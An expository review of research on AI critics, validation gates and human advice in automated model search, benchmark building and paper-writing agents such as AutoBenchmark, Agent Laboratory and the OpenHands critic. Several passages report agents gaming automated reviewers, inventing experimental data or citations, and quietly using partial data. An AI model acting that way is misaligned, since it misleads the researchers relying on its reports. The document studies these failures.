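A critic can make many mistakes without doing much harm, as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction. Suppose 20 of the 96 configurations are good. Eight random picks will include at least one of them about 86% of the time. A critic with no skill has the same chance if its mistakes are random, because each mistake is another random pick.

Now suppose the critic favours a model type that has no good configurations. Each type has 12 configurations, so the search could spend all eight rounds on that type and find nothing. If it spends only four rounds there and picks randomly in the other four, its chance of finding a good configuration is a little over 60%. The search keeps the best configuration it has found, but it loses rounds that might have produced a better one.

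Du and colleagues tested this by corrupting a search that otherwise picked well. Replacing every pick with a random one lowered the final AUC by at most 0.005. Replacing every pick with the worst remaining configuration lowered it by 0.019 to 0.093, depending on the dataset. The loss didn't exceed 0.01 until at least 60% of the picks were the worst available, so a few good rounds were usually enough to keep it small.

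Always picking the worst configuration lost only 0.084 on Adult, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.245. No search can do worse than one that always picks the worst remaining option from the same list, so the two experiments must have differed, perhaps in how they started.

The evidence that real models make repeated mistakes is more indirect. Llama-3.1-8B's choices of model type were much further from the best ones than Claude Haiku 4.5's. In one run on the Adult dataset, Llama picked LightGBM, a decision-tree method, in the first round and scored 0.930. It kept praising LightGBM but switched to other methods. None of its seven later picks beat the first, and the last scored 0.651. The bad advice did no harm in this case because the first pick was already as good as the ideal selector's.

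Similar behaviour appears in studies that use the language model only as the optimizer. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) started each search from a sensible default configuration and then let a model propose changes. On seven of eight datasets, the choice of method hardly mattered. On the eighth, random search reached 82.4% accuracy, while Claude Haiku stayed near the default at 73.3% and didn't improve further even with as many tries as random search. Of seven models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max moved away from the default and reached 82.0%.

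*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of tuning 14 settings for training a small language model. When Qwen3.5-27B chose every configuration, it soon settled on a narrow range and finished behind random search. The best method used a conventional optimization algorithm for about 70% of the trials and a language model for the other 30%. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials, the combination did worse than the algorithm alone. This was one task with two or three runs per condition, but it fits the idea that occasional advice is safer than constant advice, since the algorithm kept exploring between suggestions.

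### When a critic can beat random search

Du and colleagues also worked out a condition that a critic must meet to beat random search. In their simplified model, each of *T* rounds has one of three outcomes:

- With probability *q*, the critic is competent, and its pick is as good as the best of *m* random picks.
- With probability *β*, the critic's pick is useless, because it can't beat the best result so far.
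- Otherwise, the pick is random.

A competent round is therefore worth *m* random picks and a useless round is worth none. On average, the whole search is worth

*T* × (1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*)

random picks. This is more than *T* only if

*q*(*m* − 1) > *β*.

If *q* = 0.3, *m* = 3 and *β* = 0.3, the left side is 0.6, so the condition holds, and eight rounds are equivalent to 10.4 random picks on average. If 1% of configurations would improve on the current best, a random pick has a 1% chance of success and a competent pick has a 2.97% chance. The critic's chance per round is 0.3 × 2.97% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 1.29%, which is better than random search's 1%.

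The same critic does worse than random search if half of all configurations are good. A competent pick then succeeds 87.5% of the time, so the critic's overall chance of success per round is 0.3 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 46.25%, compared with 50% for a random pick. The two extra picks in a competent round add only 37.5 percentage points because the first pick would often have succeeded anyway, while a useless round loses 50 points.

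This is why the condition is necessary but not sufficient. An extra pick is never worth more than the first one, so a critic that wastes at least as many picks as it adds can't come out ahead. But a critic that adds more than it wastes may still lose if the extra picks are worth little. If *F* is the chance that a random pick fails to improve on the current best, the exact condition for a single round is

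*β* < *q* × (*F* + *F*² + … + *F*^(*m* − 1)).

The critic in the example needs *β* below 0.225 when *F* = 0.5, but only below about 0.59 when *F* = 0.99. Du and colleagues' datasets seem closer to the first case, since random search found good configurations easily.

The team did not measure *q*, *m* or *β* for any real critic, so a company can't use the condition to decide whether to adopt one. The formula also assumes that rounds are independent. A critic that wrongly favours one type of model is likely to make the same mistake in the next round, which makes a long run of useless picks more likely than the formula implies.

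### Ignoring bad advice

A search could follow the critic's advice only while it seems to work. Du and colleagues' validation gate compares each new configuration's validation score with the best so far. If the new score falls too far short, the search ignores the critic's next suggestion and picks at random.

They also trained a detector to recognise bad feedback from three numbers: the latest validation score, its difference from the best so far, and the fraction of rounds used. On steps from a real critic, it distinguished harmful from harmless steps with an AUC of 0.982. This overstates the detector's ability, because a step counted as harmful if it failed to beat the best score so far and a clearly better configuration was still available, and the inputs directly showed whether the first condition held. On steps that the team had deliberately corrupted, the same three numbers gave an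 AUC of only 0.76.

Across six datasets, the search without a gate finished 0.0054 below random search on average. With a simple gate that reacted whenever a pick failed to improve the result, the search finished 0.0005 above random search, and with the learned detector it finished 0.0002 below. Neither gate guarantees a result as good as random search on every dataset, partly because a gate can't recover the rounds that the critic has already wasted.

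The critic's damage here was also much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's average loss of 0.071 in the earlier table, so the gates had little harm to prevent. At best, they roughly matched random search, which doesn't need a language model. For these datasets, leaving out the critic would have been simpler and used less compute.

Gating may be more worthwhile when the critic's feedback is useful. *Opera* (2026) describes a system that filters a critic's notes before they reach a coding agent. Its most active filter applies when the critic keeps raising new issues instead of following up on one that is still open. Weaker critics depend more on the filters, which make them intervene about as often as stronger critics.

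### Advice at the start and at the end

Researchers can measure the effect of advice more directly by keeping the agent the same and adding a separate critic. *HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) did this with Biomni, an agent for biomedical research. Biomni had to answer 50 open-ended questions, such as how ageing changes muscle tissue, by analysing data on gene activity in individual cells. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 against published findings. Human experts also graded 25 answers, and GPT-4o's score was within one point of the most common expert score on 23 of them.

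The critic reviewed either the agent's first plan or the completed analysis. The table shows the average scores over three runs.

| Model running the agent | No critic | Critic at the planning stage | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

A critic at the end helped GPT-OSS-120B but slightly hurt Qwen3, and a critic at the planning stage hurt both. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that early feedback can disrupt the agent's reasoning, while feedback at the end can repair a poor answer. When they grouped the questions by the original scores of the answers, the critic at the end raised the weakest answers from 1.32 to 1.91 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 1.20 to 1.48 for Qwen3. Qwen3's middling answers fell from 2.66 to 2.09.

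Some of that pattern would probably appear without a critic. An answer that scored badly in one run may have been unlucky, so a second attempt at the same question would tend to score higher. For the same reason, a second attempt would tend to score lower where the first answer was very good. The study doesn't report how the same groups of questions changed in a repeat run without a critic, so the overall averages are better evidence than the changes within each group.

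Early advice also did the most harm in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), where Vasudev, Russak and colleagues trained a small critic to predict when an agent would fail. The critic then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. It predicted failure well, with an AUC of 0.94. But on questions that required combining facts from several documents, it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% even in the best case, and GLM-4.7's was at best unchanged.

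With Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded 57% of the time without a critic, 51% with one, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions rather than from poor predictions. All the losses on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues propose a trial of about 50 tasks before anyone switches on such a critic. The agent does each task with and without it. If *p* is the agent's failure rate without the critic, *r* is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures, then

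change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a trial on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The critic turned 12% of the failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56). On all 202 tasks, the critic's warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 points. For an agent that failed only half the time, the same two rates would give a loss of 22 points.

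The result doesn't carry over to other agents or kinds of task, because *r* and *d* vary so much. *DeReAct* (2026) reports that a critic raised Qwen3's score on SWE-bench by 6.6 points, while a critic that read the full history of Claude Opus's work lowered Opus's score on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, by 2.2 points. A trial of 50 tasks may also be too small. In the household example, the agent succeeded on only about five tasks per run, so the estimate of how often the critic spoiled a success is based on very few cases.

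## Research agents given a score, a critic and human advice

The validation score was a good guide in the automated model searches, but some research has no score that good. Suppose an agent has to write a benchmark, a set of test problems for AI models. The problems should be hard, which can be measured by how badly current models do on them, but models also do badly on a problem with a missing file or a wrong answer key.

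*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents at Meta using a system called AutoBenchmark. Its agent gets a score, a critic's verdicts and, in some runs, advice from a person.

### How AutoBenchmark works

The team had agents build three benchmarks to a person's brief. In Rebuttal Bench, the task is to judge whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. In SilentTrain Bench, the task is to fix bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message.

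In each iteration, the agent writes a benchmark of ten tasks, each with instructions, files, a reference answer and grading criteria. The system first runs the agent's own reference solution, which must earn at least 90% of the marks. Two other agents, the solvers, then attempt every task once. A language model grades their answers against the agent's criteria, and the average grade is the benchmark's score, from 0 to 100. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

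The critic consists of five separate judges, each with one question:

- Does the benchmark measure the ability it claims to measure?
- Are the files, answers and scoring correct, with no leaked answers?
- Could a stronger agent solve the tasks with the evidence supplied?
- Would progress on the benchmark be useful?
- Is the whole design good enough to publish?

A version that fails any of the five can't be selected. The agent reads the scores, the solvers' transcripts and the verdicts, then revises the accepted version with the lowest score so far. Each run lasts ten iterations.

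Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 created the benchmarks, acted as one of the two solvers, graded the answers and served as all five judges. The other solver was the weaker Muse-Glimmer-30B. To check that the tasks weren't hard only for these two models, the team also tested a Nemotron model from Nvidia after every iteration and Claude Opus 5 on the final version, and hid the results from the agent. The team did not use an outside model to check the critic.

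### What the score and the critic miss

In one version, the evidence files disclosed the verdicts that the solvers were supposed to work out, so the solvers got nearly everything right. In another, the solvers did very well because two of the bugs were textbook mistakes they had probably memorised. The scores look the same, but the first version needs the leaked notes removed and the second needs new tasks. The critic identified both problems by reading the files. It also found that a source cited as a textbook chapter was a copy of a university's home page, an error that could occur whatever the score.

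A low score can be just as misleading. In one Rebuttal Bench run, the fifth version scored 47.4, the lowest up to then, but the critic decided that the tasks weren't feasible. The agent went back to the third version and reached 43.5 at iteration 8, this time with all five judges satisfied. Without the critic, it would have built on the fifth version.

These examples show that the critic catches some defects that the score can't, but not how many it misses. Li and colleagues report no human labels for the critic's verdicts, so its true positive and true negative rates are unknown.

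False acceptances are especially harmful here because the loop keeps the accepted version with the lowest score. If the critic accepts a sound version that scores 60 and a broken one that scores 40, the loop keeps the broken one and builds all later versions on it. A false rejection usually wastes only one iteration.

The answer keys could contain such errors. One Rebuttal Bench task uses the published reviews of a neuroscience paper. A reviewer asked for experiments, the authors offered weaker evidence instead, and the reviewer called their answers satisfactory in the second round. The agent's key still marks two of the three concerns as partly resolved and the third as unresolved, so a solver that agrees with the reviewer loses marks.

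The key is defensible, since the authors didn't do everything the reviewer had asked, but it reflects the agent's own judgement, which is stricter than the expert's. If it is too strict, a low score partly measures disagreement with Muse Spark. The trial run of the reference solution wouldn't reveal this, because the agent wrote the solution to match its key. The critic might catch the problem, but it is the same model and could easily make the same error, as the finite element agents did when they repeated their own misreadings in their tests.

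According to the paper, Graveyard Bench tasks never name the failed idea, because the solver is supposed to avoid proposing it unprompted. But the published example names the idea (lockable pesticide storage for farming households), supplies the report of the trial in which it failed, and requires the solver to say whether it has been refuted. The example therefore tests reading rather than the ability to come up with good ideas. If the critic passed this version, it missed a fault under the first of its five criteria.

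### A one-sentence aim and a detailed specification

Li and colleagues compared four levels of human input. At the lowest, the agent got only general rules and chose its own subject. At the second, a person stated the aim in one sentence. At the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and chose sources for the agent to use. At the highest, the person also looked at the results partway through and wrote further instructions.

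The table shows the solvers' scores on the version each run finally selected. Nemotron's scores did not influence the agent or the selection.

| Benchmark | Human input | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One-sentence aim | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |
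| SilentTrain Bench | Specification and sources | 88.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| SilentTrain Bench | Specification, sources and later instructions | 64.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 |

On Rebuttal Bench, the one-sentence aim made little difference, while the specification and sources roughly halved the scores of Muse Spark and Nemotron. On Graveyard Bench, a one-sentence aim lowered scores by up to 13.8 points compared with no input. The specification and sources again helped more than the aim, lowering Nemotron's score from 75.4 to 52.

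Claude Opus 5 did much better on the improved benchmarks than weaker models did. Its score fell from 83.1 to 65.9 on Rebuttal Bench, but only from 90.7 to 84.4 on Graveyard Bench. Much of the difficulty added to Graveyard Bench was therefore specific to weaker models. The higher scores are reassuring in one respect, because Claude Opus 5 would also have failed a benchmark full of impossible tasks.

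The comparison with no human input is weak because it rests on a single run. That run is the baseline for both Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench, even though the agent chose a different subject in it. The drop from 90 to 84.4 is therefore between scores on two different benchmarks. It is also well within the range of chance. If a solver's marks vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over ten tasks has a standard error of about 9.5 points.

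The drop from 84.4 to 43.5 is more convincing because the subject is the same and the difference is large. Part of the drop may come from the selection rule, which picks the version with the lowest Muse Spark score and so favours versions on which Muse Spark was unlucky. That can't be the main reason, because Nemotron's score fell just as far.

It is harder to tell which part of the human input mattered, because no run had only the specification or only the sources. The agent might have built an equally hard benchmark from the sources and a one-sentence aim. Each result may also depend on how one particular run went, as it did in the model searches.

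Detailed advice at the start is not always enough. In SilentTrain Bench, the agent also had a specification and curated sources, but without further help it produced a benchmark about as easy as the one it had designed by itself.

### The fork at iteration 6

After five iterations on SilentTrain Bench, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The team then split the run into two copies that shared the same history, aim and sources. One copy continued unaided. In the other, a person gave the agent three instructions:

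- Give the solver a job that takes several hours.
- Build each task from the complete files in the sources, not from short excerpts made to stand in for them.
- Grade a repair by testing whether it fixes the original faulty behaviour, in place of a fixed checker.

To support this kind of advice, AutoBenchmark pauses and gives the person a summary of the scores and the critic's verdicts, with links to the solvers' full transcripts. The agent can consult the person's reply in later iterations.

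Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the advised copy and 88.1 on the best from the unaided one. The best advised version came from one of iterations 6 to 10, so the gain took at most five iterations. The unaided copy also improved a little, with the score falling from above 92 to 88.1, so its progress had slowed but not stopped.

This is a fairer comparison than the earlier ones because the advice came with no new sources. The gap was largest for Nemotron, at 35 points. But the comparison covers only a single fork, with ten tasks on each side. The third instruction also changed how the system graded the solvers, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. In the advised version, a hidden test runs on the repaired code, and a good explanation without a working repair doesn't pass. Some of the fall in scores may come from stricter grading of the same abilities, although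 that would also be an improvement for a benchmark about repairing code.

### Whether the person corrected the critic

None of the human advice that Li and colleagues report overturned any of the critic's verdicts. The specifications came before the critic had judged anything. On SilentTrain Bench, the critic objected that the bugs in one version were too well known, and the person addressed a similar weakness by asking for longer jobs built from complete files. The critic and the person seem to have agreed that the tasks were too easy, and the person added a way to make them harder. Similarly, the text-game agents did best when feedback listed actions they could take.

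The experiment can't show whether this advice had to come from a person. A third copy of the run, given three instructions by another model, would have helped answer that.

*When does autoresearch need a human?*, a small experiment by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, suggests that very general advice can sometimes be enough. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about eight hours trying to improve the training of a small language model. The training data was pairs of answers, with GPT-4's label for which was better. The score was the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model agreed with the label. After 50 attempts, five of which never ran because of a technical fault, the agent settled on a method that scored 0.492, slightly below the 0.5 that an untrained model gets by definition.

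A researcher then spent about five minutes in a conversation with the same model, asking it to review the attempts and propose something new. Claude suggested training a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) and using only the pairs with a clear winner. The score rose to 0.628, and a larger add-on brought it to 0.648.

The researcher had supplied no technical information. Claude had already mentioned LoRA in its notes on the tenth attempt but did not try it in the next 40 attempts.

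People also preferred the new versions. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, the first won 66.4% of the time and the second 59.7%. The agent's own best version won 52.1%, too close to half to count as an improvement. The version with the highest score wasn't the one that did best against the untrained model, although the two were about level when people compared them directly.

Prolific had a commercial interest in finding that people help, and this was only one run. It also didn't test an automatic prompt that periodically asks the agent to review its progress, which might have worked equally well. Still, the run is evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion that human advice helps only when it is concrete. The general request came after the agent had got stuck and had 50 results to consider, whereas AutoBenchmark's one-sentence aim came before any work had begun.

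### Agent Laboratory's automated reviewer

AutoBenchmark's critic was never compared directly with human judges, but the critic in an older research system was. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that take a person's research idea, read the literature, run experiments and write a paper. One language model scores the experiment code. Another, the automated reviewer, scores drafts of the paper by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the writing agent uses those scores to guide its edits.

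The system wrote 15 papers without human help, using each of three models on the same five research questions. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each. The table gives average overall scores out of 10.

| Model that wrote the papers | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Average | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Accepted NeurIPS papers score about 5.9 on average. The automated reviewer scored these papers slightly above that, and the students scored them far below it. The two also ranked the models in opposite orders. With only five papers per model, the differences between models may be chance, but the gap between the automated reviewer and the students is large and appears on every criterion. On clarity, for example, the automated reviewer gave an average of 3.6 out of 4 and the students gave 2.4.

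In an earlier test on 500 papers submitted to another conference, the automated reviewer predicted acceptance with 65% accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But people had written those papers, and a critic's error rates can change depending on who or what produced the work.

The writing agent had also revised its papers to raise this reviewer's scores, which tends to produce papers that score higher than they deserve, even if nobody intends it. Some of the papers, particularly those by GPT-4o, included made-up experimental details, yet GPT-4o's papers had the highest average score from the automated reviewer.

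### Human checkpoints in Agent Laboratory

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested a "co-pilot" mode, in which a researcher reviews the agents' work after every phase. The researcher can let them continue or make them repeat the phase with written notes, such as a request to include a paper that the literature review missed. Each participant produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a topic from the original list.

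Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers an average score of 4.38, compared with 3.8 for papers that o1-mini, the same main model, wrote alone. Soundness rose from 1.7 to 2.38 out of 4 and clarity from 2.1 to 2.63. Significance barely changed, from 2.2 to 2.25, and contribution fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.13. The researchers' notes seem to have made the papers more careful and better presented without making the findings more important.

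Even the overall gain of 0.58 could be chance. The co-pilot averages are multiples of a quarter point, which suggests only about four papers of each kind. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 282 human reviews of papers by a fully automated research system, on a similar ten-point scale, and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the scores here vary as much, the difference between ten reviews of o1-mini's unaided papers and eight of the co-pilot papers would have a standard error of about 0.8, which is larger than the gain.

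The participants were less impressed than the outside reviewers. They rated the quality of the experiments at 2.38 out of 5, whereas the students had given o1-mini's unaided papers 3.2. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the gap doesn't show that the checkpoints made the experiments worse. The participants reported trouble getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, a fault that an outside reviewer wouldn't see.

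### What later work found

The models in Agent Laboratory are now old, but newer systems still produce papers that pass the systems' own checks and disappoint human readers. FARS began experiments once a critic had approved the research proposal. If the critic kept rejecting drafts, the system went ahead with the best one. Human reviewers gave the finished papers an average score of 3.17, where 6 was the mark for acceptance. Only 17.7% of reviews gave a 6, and none gave more.

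A good proposal can lead to a poor paper, so these scores don't measure the critic's false acceptances. The reviewers' integrity checks come closer to measuring them. Before finishing a paper, FARS compared the paper's numbers with the experiment records, checked its citations and looked for unsupported claims. The human reviewers, who could read the code and logs, still reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they examined. These included mistakes in reasoning and experimental design as well as invented results or citations.

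Automated reviewers have also continued to score papers more generously than people do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 7.3 from a GPT reviewer, 6.1 from a Claude reviewer and 4.3 from people. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores also predicted acceptance better (an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI scores), but that comparison favours the human reviewers because the people who decide which papers to accept normally read the human reviews.

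*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports more favourable results for a newer version of the reviewer that Agent Laboratory adapted. Its decisions on conference submissions matched the real ones about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, even for papers published after the model's training data ended. But the test again used submissions to an ordinary conference, so it doesn't establish how well the reviewer judges papers that an agent has written with the reviewer's help.

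AI reviewers may be better at finding problems than at giving scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared reviews of papers from Nature journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of papers, although some of its criticisms were wrong. The study's AI reviewers could read the code and search the literature. An agent improving a paper can use specific criticisms even when the overall score is too high.

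A critic can detect bad research practice more accurately when it sees the logs and code as well as the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and another system on artificial tasks designed to reveal such practice. Both systems sometimes made up data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the paper. Both also favoured experiments with good results on the test data, even when the training or validation results were poor. A language model checking for these problems was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

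The later evidence on human steering is thinner. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a Claude judge gave 7.0 to both a paper written autonomously and one written with human guidance. The papers were on different topics, and given Agent Laboratory's results, a tie between two automated reviewer scores doesn't mean much. Another autonomous draft, which stalled without producing any measurements, scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* suggests that human help matters most in cases like that.

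*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven levels of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. Human help with a few important decisions produced better papers than either full autonomy or human approval at every step. Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode, which had a checkpoint after every phase, was closer to approval at every step.

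## Training a critic from the few outcomes that users leave

The human advice in AutoBenchmark and Agent Laboratory improved one benchmark or one paper at a time. The critic stayed the same, so it could make the same mistake on the next piece of work. Human feedback can also train the critic, but people who use coding agents rarely say whether the work was right. They ask for the next change, fix the code themselves or leave.

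In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on sessions of this kind from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two of the four researchers work for the company behind OpenHands.

### How the training works

The first step is to cut each session into segments. A segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. If a user asks for a login page and then for a way to reset passwords, the session has two segments. Wang and colleagues got 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

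OpenAI's o3 model then labelled each segment with 24 features. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reply, if there was one, including its tone and any request to undo the work. The other two record technical failures, one for those the agent caused and one for those it didn't. The instructions required o3 to quote evidence for every fault and to leave a feature unmarked when in doubt. Its input didn't include what happened to the code afterwards.

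That information came from two outcomes. The first is whether the project merged the pull request. Every segment that contributed to a pull request gets the same label, even if a later segment overwrote its code. The second is code survival, the share of a segment's committed lines that remain in the final merged change. If the agent commits 100 lines for the login page and the user deletes 20 before the merge, survival is 80%. Only 9,750 segments (6%) had a merge label, and 5,349 (4%) had a survival label. Wang and colleagues didn't train on users' ratings, which they describe as subjective and noisy.

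Finally, the team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to read the record of a segment and predict both its features and its outcome. Every segment trains the feature predictions, and the few with an outcome also train the outcome prediction. The model can learn to recognise a repeated failure from thousands of segments without outcomes, and needs the outcomes mainly to learn how much such a failure matters. The best version counted a segment as a success only if every line survived, so the login page would count as a failure. The training data also included 4,238 attempts at tasks from SWE-Gym, a benchmark that uses tests to score attempts.

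### What the critic improved

The team tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts at each task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The critic scored all eight, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. The table compares several versions of the critic. The AUC column shows how well each version ranks real segments whose code survived above those whose code didn't.

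| Training data | AUC on real sessions | Best of eight on SWE-bench | Gain from stopping early, in points | Attempts used when stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 8 |
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.45 | 45.6% | 12.9 | 5.12 |
| Survival, without features | 0.65 | 63.6% | 19.1 | 1.76 |
| Survival of at least half the lines, with features | 0.54 | 72.1% | 18.4 | 1.48 |
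| Survival of every line, with features | 0.69 | 73.8% | 17.7 | 1.35 |

The best critic beat random choice by 15.9 percentage points on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The choice made no difference on the other 352 tasks, so the gain over the whole benchmark is about 4.7 points. A perfect critic would have scored 100% on the 148 tasks, so this one closed a little over a third of the gap between random choice and a perfect score.

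Some of the critic's gain on the mixed pool may come from telling the two models apart. Choosing among four attempts, the critic gained 14.8 points when they came from the mixed pool, but only 3.9 when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. If one model solved about nine percentage points more of the 500 tasks than the other, always picking that model's attempts would match the critic's 73.8%. A smaller difference would still explain part of the gain.

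The critic trained only on benchmark attempts did worse than guessing on real sessions. More surprisingly, it also did worse than chance at choosing attempts on SWE-bench, by 12.3 points. It did slightly better than chance among Sonnet's attempts and much worse among Opus's, so it had probably learned signs of failure that hold for some generators but are misleading for others. That would fit the earlier evidence that a critic's error rates change with the generator.

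For early stopping, the system made one attempt at a time and accepted the first that scored above 0.5. It averaged 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than running all eight, and its success rate on the 148 tasks was 17.7 percentage points higher than with random choice. However, random choice needs only one attempt, since it is equivalent to running the agent once and submitting the result. The benchmark-only critic also gained 12.9 points with early stopping, so a critic can do well on this measure even if it ranks attempts badly.

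The results on real sessions are weaker. The best critic accepted 87% of the segments that counted as successes, and 60% of the segments it accepted were successes. Since about 54% of the test segments were successes, it must have rejected only about a third of the segments that didn't count as successes. The critics that judged comments on student code were similarly lenient. A good SWE-bench result doesn't guarantee a good critic for real sessions. One version scored 72.1% on SWE-bench, but its AUC on real sessions was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

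The team also used the critic to choose training examples for a coding agent. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks that could easily be chance. The score rose to 50.4% when the team instead used examples whose code had survived. The few real outcomes seem to have been more useful for choosing examples than the critic's predictions.

OpenHands now offers the critic to its users. In an example from OpenHands' documentation, the feedback sent to the agent gives its work a 52% likelihood of success and "insufficient testing" a score of 82%. This is more helpful than a bare rejection, but it doesn't locate a fault in the code. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the critic as the first of two layers. The planned second layer will examine the patch itself.

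### A critic that learns from expert ratings

Few organisations have 38,000 conversations to learn from, so Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, designed a method for a small number of expert ratings. The team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, applied it to letters that the public sends during environmental reviews. Their system, CommentNEPA, summarises each letter, extracts its concerns with supporting quotes, sorts the concerns into categories and summarises each category.

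The method changes the prompts and leaves the models alone. A language model writes several candidate prompts for each step, and the system uses the ones with a low average loss (a measure of error) more often. If prompt *i* has an average loss of *L*ᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

exp(−*β* × *L*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*β* × *L*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the prompts, including an option to try a new one, and *β* sets how strongly the system favours the best. The option to try a new prompt counts as having the average loss of the prompts tried so far. With *β* = 5 and two prompts whose losses are 0.2 and 0.6, that average is 0.4, and the system picks the better prompt about 67% of the time.

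The loss for the prompts that summarise and sort usually comes from a critic, which has competing prompts of its own. When an expert rates an output, each critic prompt that rated the same output gets a loss equal to the squared difference between the two ratings. If an expert gives a summary 3 out of 10, a critic prompt that gave it 8 has a loss of 25 and one that gave it 4 has a loss of 1, so the system will use the second more often. The critic then rates many outputs that no expert has seen, and those ratings determine which summarising and sorting prompts the system uses.

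This is an efficient way to use a few ratings, if it works. But Raab and colleagues used no expert ratings in their evaluation. They ran CommentNEPA unaided on 1,616 letters from four projects and compared the results with work that experts had already done. About 74% of the sentences it quoted were also in the experts' selections, but it quoted only 23% of the sentences that the experts had selected. The second figure is low partly because some experts mark long passages where the system picks out a few sentences.

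The only evidence of learning comes from a toy task with 100 trials, in which the model had to count words containing "rare letters" without being told which letters were rare. A program supplied the correct answer every time, and the average loss fell. This shows the system can find better prompts with constant, accurate feedback, which is very different from occasional ratings by experts. Raab and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether expert feedback improves the system, and PNNL's list of the project's publications up to April 2026 includes no later study that tests this.

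Experts might also miss the system's main weakness, leaving out relevant quotes, when they rate the output. They can easily spot an irrelevant quote in the extracted list, but they have to go back to the letter to notice a missing one.

### Turning comments into metrics

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) uses written comments, which contain more information than a rating. A person reads the record of an agent's run and writes what the agent did well or badly, for instance that it didn't choose the phone the user had asked for. A language model splits the comment into separate points and matches each to something the agent did. Another model groups similar behaviours into metrics, each with a definition and examples. A critic follows these as instructions and marks each new run as good, bad or not applicable on every metric, so the metrics aren't automatic in the sense used so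 far.

The system chooses a set of metrics by measuring how many of the points people raised also appear in the critic's verdicts. With about 80 comments for most kinds of task, the critic matched 60% of the points about simulated social conversations and 88% of those about web browsing. On comments held back for testing, the match rates were less than five percentage points lower.

The team then used the metrics to improve agents, with 18 new comments in each round. They first tested this on Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. Two of the researchers rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the metrics, without considering how often it won. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7%. They had worked on only six of the 40 tasks, and the agent also improved on the others. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, they used the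 metrics to select training examples, and success rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Success did not improve significantly when they selected examples with a critic that judged only whether the agent had reached its goal.

Each comment took less than five minutes to write, but five of the researchers wrote them, and ordinary users might write less useful ones. The puzzle experiment also didn't test whether the same two people would have done just as well rewriting the prompt from the same comments without the metrics.

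The critic's verdicts also improved much faster than the agent's results. On WebVoyager, the average share of good marks rose by 24 points over the three rounds, while the agent's success rate rose by 4.9 points. Metrics the team added along the way may explain some of the difference, but anyone who looked only at the critic's marks would have greatly overestimated the agent's progress.

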